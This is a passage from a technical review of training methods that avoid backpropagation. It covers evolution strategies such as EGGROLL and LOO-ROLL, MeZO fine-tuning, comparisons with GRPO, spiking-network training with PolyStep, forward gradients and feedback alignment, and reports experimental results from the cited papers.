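One measurement gives the slope of the loss in one direction. The estimate multiplies that slope by the whole random direction, most of which has nothing to do with the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the resulting error exactly for an m × n matrix, assuming that the loss changes in a straight line over the range of the noise. If G is the true gradient and Ĝ the estimate from N directions, each tested both ways, then:

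E‖Ĝ − G‖² = (κ/N) · ‖G‖²

κ = mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

For a 256 × 256 matrix at rank one, κ is 65,536 + 1 + 1,026 = 66,563. An estimate from one direction therefore has a squared error about 66,563 times the squared length of the gradient. EGG's largest population has 524,288 directions, which reduces this ratio to 0.13.

That error assumes the algorithm perturbs only one matrix, but EGGROLL perturbs all of them together, and noise from each matrix disturbs the estimates for the others. Applying the same calculation to all 4.9 million weights gives a relative squared error of about 9.3 with 524,288 directions and 4.9 million with one direction. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way, is about 0.3 for the largest population and typically about 1/2,200 for a single direction. The real errors are probably larger, because EGG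 keeps only the sign of each comparison.

Noise slows training by forcing the algorithm to take smaller steps. If the loss curves equally in every direction and the relative squared error is K, both the best learning rate and the progress per update shrink by a factor of 1 + K. By this estimate, an update from the largest population makes about a tenth as much progress as an exact gradient step, and an update from one pair makes about a five-millionth as much. Sarkar and colleagues did find that a model trained with a population of 2 learned far less from the same text than models trained with larger populations.

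Larger populations help only with enough data. In further tests, the number of sequences needed for near-best results was about the population size divided by 4,096. The largest population would therefore need 256 sequences per update, whereas the main experiment used 16. With four sequences, quadrupling the population from 262,144 to 1,048,576 made almost no difference.

Rank-one noise adds little error. The last term of κ increases the error by 1.6% at a width of 256 and 0.1% at 4,096. On 16 × 16 blocks of a language model, where the formula predicts an increase of 25.7%, Kaya and Hashemi measured 26.4%. They also found that, in theory, rank-one noise can change the average update so that it is no longer the gradient of any function. In a constructed example, it pushes the weights away from a maximum of the score. This cannot happen when the loss is quadratic, and it hardly seems to matter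 in practice. In fine-tuning tests, raising the rank from one to eight brought no reliable improvement and made each update 12–25% slower. The size of the noise mattered far more, and quadrupling it reduced the average reward by 70% or more.

### Fine-tuning from two forward passes

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 66 billion weights using one random direction per update, although the variance formula suggests that a single direction should be almost useless for a model that large. Their method, MeZO, is a version of a technique that James Spall published in 1992. For each update, it picks a direction, measures the loss on either side of the current weights, and moves the weights along that direction in proportion to the difference. MeZO regenerates the direction from a random seed instead of storing it,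 so training takes no more memory than running the model. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, it could train a model of 30 billion weights, while backpropagation with Adam could train one of only 2.7 billion.

On a model with 13 billion weights, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on seven of 11 tasks. MeZO needed 20,000 updates instead of 625, although each was much faster. The gap could be large on the other tasks. On CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, the best version of MeZO scored 69.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 83.9%. *Addax* (2024) also reports that MeZO learns more slowly and ends with worse results than methods that use the gradient. *AdaMeZO* (2026) adds Adam-style updates to MeZO without the extra memory that Adam usually needs.

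MeZO can work because noise does harm only in directions where the loss curves. Let g be the true gradient and H the table of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. After a step of size ε based on one random direction, the expected change in the loss is approximately:

−ε‖g‖² + ½ε²(‖g‖² · tr H + 2gᵀHg)

The first term is progress and the second is mostly damage from noise. The trace tr H is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If all d directions have the same curvature c, tr H is dc, and the steps have to be about d times smaller than with the exact gradient. If only 100 directions have curvature c and the rest are flat, tr H is 100c, and the slowdown is about 100-fold however many weights there are. The ratio of tr H to the largest curvature is called the effective rank. Malladi and colleagues proved that MeZO's speed depends on the effective rank near the current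 weights instead of the number of weights.

Two of their findings support this explanation. MeZO learned at about the same rate whether it trained all the weights or only a small set of added ones, so the number of weights was not the main limit. It also worked only with prompts that phrased the task as ordinary text, such as a review followed by a blank for "great" or "terrible". A pretrained model can already do most of what such a prompt requires, so training needs to change the weights in only a few directions. A model that starts from random weights has much more to learn, which probably explains why two perturbations per update were not enough for EGG.

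MeZO can also train on accuracy, which changes in jumps as answers switch from wrong to right. A 350-million-weight model trained this way reached 92.7% on a test of film-review sentiment, up from 79.0% without training and close to the 93.3% that MeZO reached with the usual smooth loss. On a question-sorting task with more classes, however, training on accuracy, which ignores how close the wrong answers were to being right, reached only 68.6%, compared with 94.3% with the smooth loss.

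### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Reasoning tasks often provide only a reward for the final answer. Researchers usually fine-tune language models on these tasks with reinforcement learning, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each question, compares their rewards with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Evolution strategies need only the reward for each perturbed model.

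In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of models with up to eight billion weights, using just 30 perturbations per update. Earlier work had often used 10,000 or more on networks with a few million weights. They tested the models on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised the score of a three-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO raised it to 32.5%. Evolution strategies also came first on all seven models.

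Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolution-strategies code but with a different implementation of GRPO. The two studies have two models in common.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
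| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's scores differ far more between the studies than evolution strategies' scores do, even though Qiu and colleagues searched for good GRPO settings for each model. Much of the original advantage of evolution strategies therefore seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline. On three mathematics tests, Abdi and colleagues found that the methods scored within about four points of each other, with GRPO usually ahead.

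EGGROLL's results are similarly mixed. On Countdown, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% when trained with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given equal hardware and time. The recurrent design suits EGGROLL because each generated answer takes little memory. One GPU could hold 1,024 answers at a time with EGGROLL, but only 64 with GRPO. On a four-billion-weight Transformer, EGGROLL and reinforcement learning both raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 28.0% to 41.4%. EGGROLL used 2,048 perturbations per update, and the reinforcement-learning figures came from an earlier paper. Evolution strategies can therefore roughly match reinforcement learning here, but they don't reliably beat it.

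Random perturbation can also tune models that backpropagation handles badly. Sarkar and colleagues rounded a model's seven billion weights to 8-bit integers, which left it unable to solve any problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They then used EGGROLL to train the rounded model to imitate the original, which restored part of its ability.

### One evaluation per direction

EGGROLL normally tests each direction twice. Kaya and Hashemi introduced LOO-ROLL, which tests each direction once and compares its score with the average score of all the other perturbations. This comparison removes the part of the score that all the perturbations share, as the second test did. The same number of evaluations can then cover twice as many directions, which halved the squared error of the gradient estimate in their tests.

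They fine-tuned Qwen models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Given equal time, LOO-ROLL gained the following over EGGROLL, in percentage points:

| Model size | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| 8 billion | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion | 7.9 | 8.1 |

Of the 14 combinations of model and task, 11 showed a statistically significant gain and none showed a significant loss. These gains came from making more updates. On MATH-500, LOO-ROLL averaged 523 updates in about 29 hours with the largest model, compared with 200 for EGGROLL. When LOO-ROLL instead used the saved evaluations to test twice as many directions per update, 13 of the 14 comparisons showed no clear difference.

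Extra updates therefore helped a lot, even though halving the error of each update had almost no benefit. This fits the idea that most of the noise in fine-tuning falls in flat directions and does little harm. It also suggests that the EGGROLL runs were still improving when they stopped. Both methods used the same learning rate, so a higher one for EGGROLL might have narrowed the gap.

### Weight drift and forgetting

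Noise in flat directions does not disappear. Evolution strategies add some to the weights at every update, and nothing in the new task removes it. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out how far it carries the model. In their version, the algorithm rescales the scores in each population to have a variance of 1. In a flat direction, the scores are unrelated to the noise, so each update moves a weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. After T updates to d weights, the expected squared distance from the starting point is:

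α²Td/N

In this experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30, and the model had about four billion weights. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore a random walk, and the useful part was too small to affect the total. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same stages of training.

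The two methods still reached similar accuracy. After 300 updates on a single task, evolution strategies beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on each of four tasks. The two methods moved the weights in directions almost at right angles to each other, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Yet blending the two sets of weights in any proportion produced models that performed about as well as the originals, as expected if most of the difference between the two sets lies in flat directions.

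Changing the weights in a direction that barely affects one task may still affect another. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Ending training as soon as the new task stops improving would therefore avoid some of the damage.

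The losses vary by test. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Those runs used 100 updates per task. With 300, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply.

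Both studies used 30 perturbations per update, and the drift formula implies that using more would reduce forgetting. At the same learning rate and number of updates, 2,048 perturbations would reduce the drift distance by a factor of about eight.

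## Spiking networks trained from loss values alone

Evolution strategies can train a language model whose values have 255 levels. Spiking units have only two possible outputs, but perturbation methods can still train small networks of them without a substitute derivative. PolyStep, one such method, reached 93.0% accuracy on MNIST, using 15.5 million evaluations of the loss to make 3,180 updates. In a test with PolyStep, a network with 4.2 million weights learned nothing.

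### How large the trial changes must be

A perturbation method gets no information from two trials with the same loss. The earlier figures for 8-bit values come from a test by Le on a layer of 1,538 weights that classifies text from the outputs of GPT-2, whose own weights stayed fixed. For each pair of trials, Le moved all the layer's weights by random amounts of typical size μ, once in each direction, and compared the two losses. One version of the layer rounded its weights to multiples of 0.01, and another kept only their signs. The table gives the share of pairs with identical losses.

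| Size of change, μ | 8-bit weights | One-bit weights | Unrounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.04% |

At μ = 0.001, the typical change to a weight is only a tenth of the rounding step. This is enough because all the weights change at once and only a few have to cross a rounding boundary.

In a spiking network for MNIST, 69% of the threshold crossings that Le examined left the loss unchanged, compared with 11% in an 8-bit network. The spiking network's loss depends only on how many spikes each output unit emits, so an extra spike in the hidden layer may not change it.

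The earlier network with one hidden unit shows how the best noise size depends on the distance to the threshold. With w₁ = 0.2, the unit is 0.3 short of firing. If w₁ receives normal noise of size σ, the slope of the firing probability is

φ(0.3/σ) / σ

where φ is the standard bell curve. The earlier value of 0.81, for σ = 0.3, is the peak, because σ then equals the distance to the threshold. With noise ten times larger the slope is still 0.13, but with noise ten times smaller it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. For a single unit, then, too much noise is far less harmful than too little. In a large network, heavy noise on every weight also disrupts all the other units.

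### Forward gradients

Calculating the slope exactly, instead of estimating it from two losses, does not help. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, introduced the forward gradient. It takes a random direction v, finds the exact rate at which the loss changes along v, and multiplies the direction by that rate:

g = (∇E · v) v

Forward-mode automatic differentiation finds the rate in a single forward pass. It carries each value's rate of change through the network along with the value, so it needs no backward pass or stored activations.

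In the logistic version of the one-unit network, the true gradient for (w₁, w₂) is (−0.129, −0.281). Along v = (1, 1) the loss changes at a rate of −0.410, which gives a forward gradient of (−0.410, −0.410). Along v = (1, −1) the rate is 0.152, which gives (0.152, −0.152). Each estimate is poor, but their average is the true gradient.

With a step unit, the hidden output's rate of change is zero in every direction. The unit is off at w₁ = 0.2, so changing w₂ has no effect either, and the forward gradient is zero for every v. If the unit were on, changing w₂ would produce a nonzero rate of change, but the resulting change in w₁ would be noise that averages to zero. If the output layer also uses step units, the forward gradient is zero for all the weights.

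*Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) defines the rate as the limit of

(E(w + δv) − E(w)) / δ

as δ shrinks to zero. On a flat shelf the numerator is zero for every small δ. Weight perturbation, as *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) explains, instead compares the losses at two separate points. It is less accurate than a forward gradient in a smooth network, but the gap between the points allows it to detect a jump.

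In a large smooth network, a forward gradient is almost at right angles to the true gradient, as is an estimate from a single random perturbation. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025) improves the forward gradient by using the next layer's slopes and weights to choose directions. This method would fail with step units because their slopes are zero.

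Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, choose directions from the layer's inputs instead. A weight change that leaves every unit's total the same on the current examples cannot affect the loss, so their method concentrates on changes that move the totals most. It beat plain weight perturbation by 3.5 to 15 percentage points on small image-classification networks. The derivation assumes a differentiable network and small changes, and the experiments used a variant of ReLU. The basic idea should also apply to step units, because a weight change that does not alter the totals cannot push any unit across its threshold.

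### What EGGROLL's guarantee covers

Evolution strategies recover the ordinary gradient when the noise is very small, and the proof extends to EGGROLL. Sarkar and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth within some fixed distance of the current weights, although it may have jumps farther out. Gaussian noise of size σ on d weights moves the network about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, almost all the perturbed networks stay inside the smooth region, and jumps outside it stop affecting the update.

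In a pure step network the smooth region is flat, so noise small enough to stay within it is useless. Learning requires enough noise to leave the flat region, where the guarantee no longer applies. Sarkar and colleagues also show that the update can grow without limit, even for some simple smooth functions, if σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. The theorem does not cover their integer language model either, because an integer weight cannot change by less than one level and the model's loss therefore has no smooth region. The evidence that EGGROLL can train such a model is entirely experimental.

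### How PolyStep chooses an update

PolyStep makes changes large enough to cross thresholds and arranges them systematically. Le first reduces the number of values to search by giving each layer a fixed set of random directions and adjusting only the distance moved along each one. For a spiking network with about 100,000 weights, this leaves about 4,300 coordinates. Each update then has four steps:

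1. Divide the coordinates into blocks of eight.
2. Around each block's current position, place nine equally spaced probe points and rotate the whole arrangement at random. In two dimensions, the equivalent is the three corners of a triangle.
3. Measure the loss at each probe point while holding all the other blocks still.
4. Move each block along a weighted average of its nine probe directions, with more weight on those that gave a lower loss. All the blocks move together.

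If Cᵥ is the loss at probe v, the softmax formula gives its weight:

pᵥ = exp(−Cᵥ/τ) / Σ exp(−Cᵤ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the probes in the block. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best probe. If uᵥ is the direction to probe v and ℓ the step length, the block moves by ℓ · Σ pᵥuᵥ.

Suppose w₁ and w₂ in the one-unit step network form a single block, starting at (0.2, 0.8), with three probes at a distance of 0.4. One probe lies directly along w₁ and raises it to 0.6, which turns the unit on and gives a loss of 0.02. The other two lower w₁ to 0, so the unit stays off and the loss is 0.5. With τ = 0.5, the probes' weights are 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22, and their weighted average direction is (0.35, 0). A step length of 1 takes w₁ to 0.55, so the unit turns on. If the probes had been at a distance of 0.2, all three losses would have been 0.5, the directions would have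 cancelled, and the block would not have moved.

The arrangement of probes matters because directions can cancel even when the losses differ. Suppose the probes lie in opposite pairs, one pair along each of two axes. If both probes on the first axis give a loss of 0 and both on the second give 1, the average direction is zero. Le proves that probes arranged in a triangle, or in its higher-dimensional versions, always produce some movement when the losses differ. This movement can still raise the loss, except in special cases such as when the loss, like a single threshold, never falls as one weighted sum of the coordinates increases.

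### PolyStep on hard spiking units

Le tested PolyStep on MNIST with a network of 784 inputs, 128 hidden spiking units and ten spiking outputs, running for 15 time steps. The output unit with the most spikes gave the answer. Le compared PolyStep with methods including OpenAI-ES, a standard form of evolution strategies, and CMA-ES, which adapts the shape of its noise during training. Le tried the same number of settings for each gradient-free method.

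| Method | Updates | Loss evaluations | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyStep | 3,180 | 15.54 million | 93.0% |
| OpenAI-ES | 485,645 | 15.54 million | 79.6% |
| CMA-ES | 64,684 | 15.54 million | 77.1% |
| EGGROLL | 485,645 | 15.54 million | 55.3% |
| MeZO | 3,180 | 6,360 | 55.4% |
| Adam, smooth spikes | 3,180 | 3,180 | 86.3% |

PolyStep beat OpenAI-ES in all five runs, and its results varied much less. OpenAI-ES and CMA-ES learned faster at first, so PolyStep's advantage appears only with a large budget. MeZO had far fewer evaluations, so its score is a poor guide to what it could achieve.

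The Adam row does not show that PolyStep beats surrogate gradients, because the comparison did not include them. Surrogate gradients keep the hard spikes in the forward pass, but in the Adam test Le replaced those spikes with a steep S-shaped curve in both the forward and backward passes, and then tested the smooth network. Its accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points.

The softmax formula does not seem to explain PolyStep's lead. In a separate test on hard spiking units, four ways of turning losses into weights scored between 72.0% and 78.4%, with no statistically clear winner. Other settings matter a great deal. In one run, gradually shrinking the step length, as one of the convergence theorems requires, lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 68.0%.

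Ordinary evolution strategies beat PolyStep on some other tasks when given the same number of evaluations. In a network that classified clothing images using attention that selects a single item, OpenAI-ES scored 86.95% and PolyStep 86.41%, and OpenAI-ES took about a fifth as long. OpenAI-ES also did better on MAX-SAT, a logic problem where variables are set to true or false to make as many clauses as possible hold. With 5,000 variables, it satisfied 98.96% of the clauses and PolyStep 98.15%. The two methods performed almost equally well on a network that sends each input to one of four modules.

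PolyStep's main weakness is the number of evaluations each update needs, which grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. The spiking network needed about 4,900 evaluations per update, each on a batch of up to 512 images. With 4,096 coordinates, a budget of 500,000 evaluations allows only about 100 updates. Le trained a Transformer with 4.2 million weights from scratch to classify sentences as positive or negative, and it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Too few updates is a likely cause, but this was a single run and the actual cause is unknown.

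Memory is the clearest advantage of using only forward passes. In a larger spiking network, increasing the number of time steps from 25 to 400 raised the memory for a forward pass from 32 to 52 megabytes. The memory for backpropagation, which has to store every step, rose from 132 to 1,538 megabytes. These figures exclude the memory PolyStep needs for its probes.

### Low-rank evolution strategies on camera events

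Patankar and Gowda (2026) included a surrogate-gradient baseline with hard spikes in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*. They used N-MNIST, a version of MNIST filmed with a moving camera that records only changes in brightness. Their network had 2,312 inputs, 64 hidden spiking units and ten spiking outputs, with about 149,000 weights in total. Each recording covered ten time steps.

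| Method | Test accuracy | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient | 94.0% | |
| Full-rank evolution strategies | 76.2% | 13.0 |
| EGGROLL, rank 1 | 78.8% | 3.4 |
| EGGROLL, rank 2 | 72.3% | 6.0 |
| EGGROLL, rank 4 | 79.2% | 5.8 |
| EGGROLL, rank 8 | 72.8% | 5.9 |

The rank probably has little effect on accuracy. Rank 2 has a low average because one of its three runs ended at 58.4%, while the other two reached about 79%. The speed comparison favours EGGROLL because the full-rank version tested its perturbations one after another, while EGGROLL tested them in parallel. Training with EGGROLL took only 100 updates, about ten minutes at rank 4 on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

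Patankar and Gowda attribute the 15-point gap with surrogate gradients mainly to this short training. More updates might help, but in Le's experiments on a spiking network of similar size, OpenAI-ES made nearly half a million updates and still averaged 79.6%, and EGGROLL did much worse. Those runs used populations of only 32, so a larger population may matter more than longer training.

### Keeping random changes that do no harm

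An even simpler method changes one weight at random and keeps the change unless the loss rises. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) calls this Monte Carlo training. It resembles Madaline Rule II, except that it picks weights at random instead of looking for the unit whose total input is closest to its threshold. In the main experiments, each trial changed a weight by up to 0.01 and measured the loss on all 60,000 MNIST training images. To save time, the program stored the inputs to one layer and tried many changes there before moving to another.

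Monte Carlo training reached 98.3% test accuracy on a network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and about 334,000 weights. Backpropagation with Adam reached 98.2% on the same network. With 19 hidden layers, Monte Carlo training reached 97.0%, although it changed fewer than half of the weights on average. It could also train a network just by setting weights to zero, which amounts to learning a mask without the straight-through estimator. At a width of 256, this left about a third of the weights nonzero.

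Zhao reports about 2.5 hours for Monte Carlo training and 23 minutes for backpropagation, and says these are within the same order of magnitude. The real gap is probably much larger, because the backpropagation program must have been very inefficient. One hundred passes through MNIST with a network of this size take about 10¹³ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Larger tasks were slow even by Zhao's figures. A three-layer Transformer trained for 48 hours on Shakespeare's text predicted the next character correctly 47% of the time.

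None of these experiments used step units. Zhao argues that the method should work with them because it needs only the loss. The rule can still make progress where the loss is flat because it accepts changes that leave the loss the same, which lets a weight wander at random until it crosses a threshold. If the crossing lowers the loss, the rule then rejects any change that would undo it.

This wandering can be very slow. In the one-unit step network, moving w₁ the required 0.3 in changes of up to 0.01 would typically take about 2,700 accepted changes. The weights in Zhao's three-hidden-layer network averaged fewer than three accepted changes each. A large training set makes the problem easier, because among 60,000 images some will usually put a unit close to its threshold, where even a small change can flip its output.

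## Networks trained with random feedback weights

Backpropagation avoids the slowness of perturbation methods by giving each hidden unit its own error signal, but its backward path needs a copy of the forward weights. Feedback alignment keeps the separate error signals and replaces the copied weights with fixed random ones. It works well in small fully connected networks because the forward weights adapt to the random ones. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 27.4% accuracy in 2026 tests, compared with 68.2% for backpropagation. Methods that come closer to backpropagation's accuracy learn their feedback weights. Random feedback alone cannot train hidden step units.

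### Three ways to send the error back

Stephen Grossberg called the need for matching backward weights the weight transport problem. A brain cannot read the same weights again the way a computer program can. Nerve fibres carry some substances backwards, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues point out in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016) that this transport is orders of magnitude too slow to solve the problem.

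Feedback alignment sends the error back layer by layer through random weights b. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead sent the output error directly to every hidden layer through random weights c.

| Method | Error signal for hidden unit j |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ |
| Feedback alignment | δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ bⱼₖ δₖ |
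| Direct feedback alignment | δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₘ cⱼₘ eₘ |

Here eₘ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the total input of output unit m. All three methods then change each weight by −ε times δⱼ times the output of the unit the weight comes from, and train the output layer with its exact gradient. Direct feedback alignment can update all the hidden layers in parallel as soon as the output error is available.

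### Why a random weight can work

Take a linear network with two weights, y = w₂w₁x, and a single example with x = 1 and desired output d = 1. Both weights start at zero. Backpropagation cannot change them, because the derivative for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. Feedback alignment uses a fixed number b in place of w₂ when it updates w₁. With e = y − d, the updates are:

Δw₁ = −ε · e · b

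Δw₂ = −ε · e · w₁

With b = −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, training goes as follows.

| Updates | w₁ | w₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.92 | −0.63 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −1.06 | −0.90 | 0.96 |

The first weight, w₁, takes the sign of b, and the second, w₂, takes the sign of w₁. If the desired output were −1, w₁ would move the other way, but w₂ would still take the sign of b. When both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, w₂ equals w₁²/(2b) whatever the examples are. Since b and w₂ then have the same sign, feedback alignment changes w₁ in the same direction as backpropagation would. In a larger network, the random feedback is useful if its error signal lies within 90 degrees of backpropagation's.

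This works only if the output weight can change. If w₂ were fixed at 0.8 and b at −0.5, w₁ would move the wrong way forever. If w₂ started at 0.8 but could change, the error would rise and then fall as w₂ shrank and changed sign. Nøkland saw the same pattern in a network with three hidden layers. Backpropagation had brought the training error down to about 5% with the first layer frozen at random weights. When direct feedback alignment began to train that layer, the error rose and then fell to zero.

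Random feedback weights give results close to backpropagation's on small tasks. Lillicrap and colleagues reported an average test error of 2.1% on MNIST with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. In Nøkland's tests on a network with two hidden layers of 800 tanh units, the error was 1.60% with backpropagation, 1.64% with feedback alignment and 1.74% with direct feedback alignment. The gap was larger for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the error was 22.5% with backpropagation, 27.1% with feedback alignment and 26.9% with direct feedback alignment.

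### Alignment, then memorisation

Output weights that only copied the random feedback weights could not fit most data. In *Align, then memorise*, Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020) explain how a network can align its weights with the feedback weights and still fit the data. They trained small networks to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network, using units with an S-shaped response from −1 to 1.

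In the alignment phase, the output weights grow in the direction of the feedback weights until the hidden layer receives nearly the same updates as it would with backpropagation. The test error then stops falling for a while because the output layer nearly copies the random feedback. In the memorisation phase, the output weights lose some of this alignment as they fit the data.

A network can have many equally good solutions. For example, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of an S-shaped unit leaves the network's output unchanged. Backpropagation may reach any of these solutions, depending on the starting weights, while random feedback leads to the one most closely aligned with the feedback weights. Deeper networks show the same effect. When Refinetti and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights but with the same random feedback, the cosine similarity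 between their final weights was between 0.5 and 1, compared with at most 0.01 for backpropagation.

ReLU units lack this symmetry, so some of the feedback weights need to have the right signs from the start. Suppose the correct network has two ReLU units, both with positive output weights. The learner then needs at least two units with positive feedback weights. Extra hidden units make random feedback more reliable, because the probability of getting at least two positive signs rises from 25% with two units to 50% with three and 96% with eight.

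For deep linear networks that start at zero, Refinetti and colleagues proved that alignment is guaranteed when there is only one output. With several outputs, it works best when the errors on different outputs are uncorrelated and similar in size. A convolutional layer generally cannot align, because its weights, written out as a full matrix, are mostly zeros with the same few numbers repeated. No choice of those numbers can match a product of two random matrices.

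*How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) describes a proof that very wide networks trained with feedback alignment can reach zero training error even if the forward and feedback weights never align. A wide network can often fit the data by training only its output layer and leaving the hidden layer random, so low training error in such networks is weak evidence that the feedback is useful.

### Failures on ImageNet

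Networks trained with random feedback weights did poorly in their first large test, reported in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. The test used a network whose units each receive input from a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but do not share weights. On ImageNet, feedback alignment reached 6.9% accuracy, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation. Direct feedback alignment ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte GPU because it needs a random weight from every output to every hidden unit.

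*Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reports that ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, scored only 9.5% with feedback alignment, against 66.9% with backpropagation. Giving each feedback weight the sign of the matching forward weight, but not its size, raised the score to 62.1%. *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott, 2018) also reports that matching the signs could make training competitive with backpropagation. This still requires weight transport, although only one bit per weight. In a network with one-bit weights, the sign is the whole weight, so the method is the same as backpropagation.

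Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, found another reason for the failures, which is that random feedback keeps producing updates in nearly the same few directions. They counted directions with a measure that equals ten for ten equally strong directions and is close to one when a single direction dominates. In a network with four convolutional layers, 100 successive gradients covered almost 100 directions with backpropagation, but only about 12 with feedback alignment by the end of training. Alignment depends on the forward weights moving towards the feedback weights, so restricting how the forward weights move can stop alignment early.

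They tried two remedies. Muon is an optimiser that gives equal strength to every direction present in an update, and batch normalisation makes the hidden values more varied. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with neither remedy and with both.

| Method | AlexNet, neither | AlexNet, both | ResNet-18, neither | ResNet-18, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 53.0% | 56.6% | 60.3% | 68.2% |
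| Feedback alignment | 0.1% | 20.2% | failed | 27.4% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.2% | 26.2% | failed | 17.6% |

Adding random noise to the updates also increased the number of directions but did not bring the same gains, so the extra directions have to come from the error signal. The remedies make learning possible where it had failed completely, but a gap of about 30 to 50 points remains. Muon needs information about a whole weight matrix, so using it gives up the local updates that made random feedback attractive as a model of the brain.

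### Feedback weights that learn

Training the feedback weights closes most of the gap with backpropagation. The Kolen–Pollack method changes each forward weight and the corresponding feedback weight by the same amount, then shrinks both slightly. The equal changes don't affect the difference between the two weights, but the shrinkage reduces it. If the weights shrink by 0.1% at each update, the difference halves about every 700 updates, so the two sets become almost equal even though neither is copied from the other.

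The weight mirror estimates the forward weights by adding noise to one layer and measuring its effect on the next. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) tested the weight mirror and the Kolen–Pollack method with ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The weight mirror reached 69.8% accuracy, Kolen–Pollack 70.8% and backpropagation 69.9%, while plain feedback alignment reached only 2.6%.

Equal forward and backward weights are still implausible in a brain. Li and Benna (2024), in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, avoid them with product feedback alignment. This method sends the error through fixed random weights B to an extra group of units, then through learned weights R to the hidden layer. Training changes R so that the product RB approaches the transposed forward weights, although neither R nor B matches them alone. This works if BᵀB is close to the identity matrix, as it is when B is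 random and the extra group is much larger than the layer that sends the error. In their MNIST test, the extra group was ten times as large.

On ImageNet, product feedback alignment trained ResNet-18 to 68.5% accuracy, or 69.3% when B's columns were exactly orthogonal, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation. This shows that accurate feedback does not require matching pairs of connections. However, R has to be trained to encode the forward weights, so the result is not evidence for purely random feedback.

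*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small two-layer network to each hidden layer and trains it to predict the correct answer from that layer's output. The derivatives of this small network replace the fixed random weights in direct feedback alignment. They change with the hidden layer's current values, as the true derivatives do.

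| Network on ImageNet | Direct feedback | Nonlinear direct feedback | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer | 0.7% | 66.3% | 73.6% |

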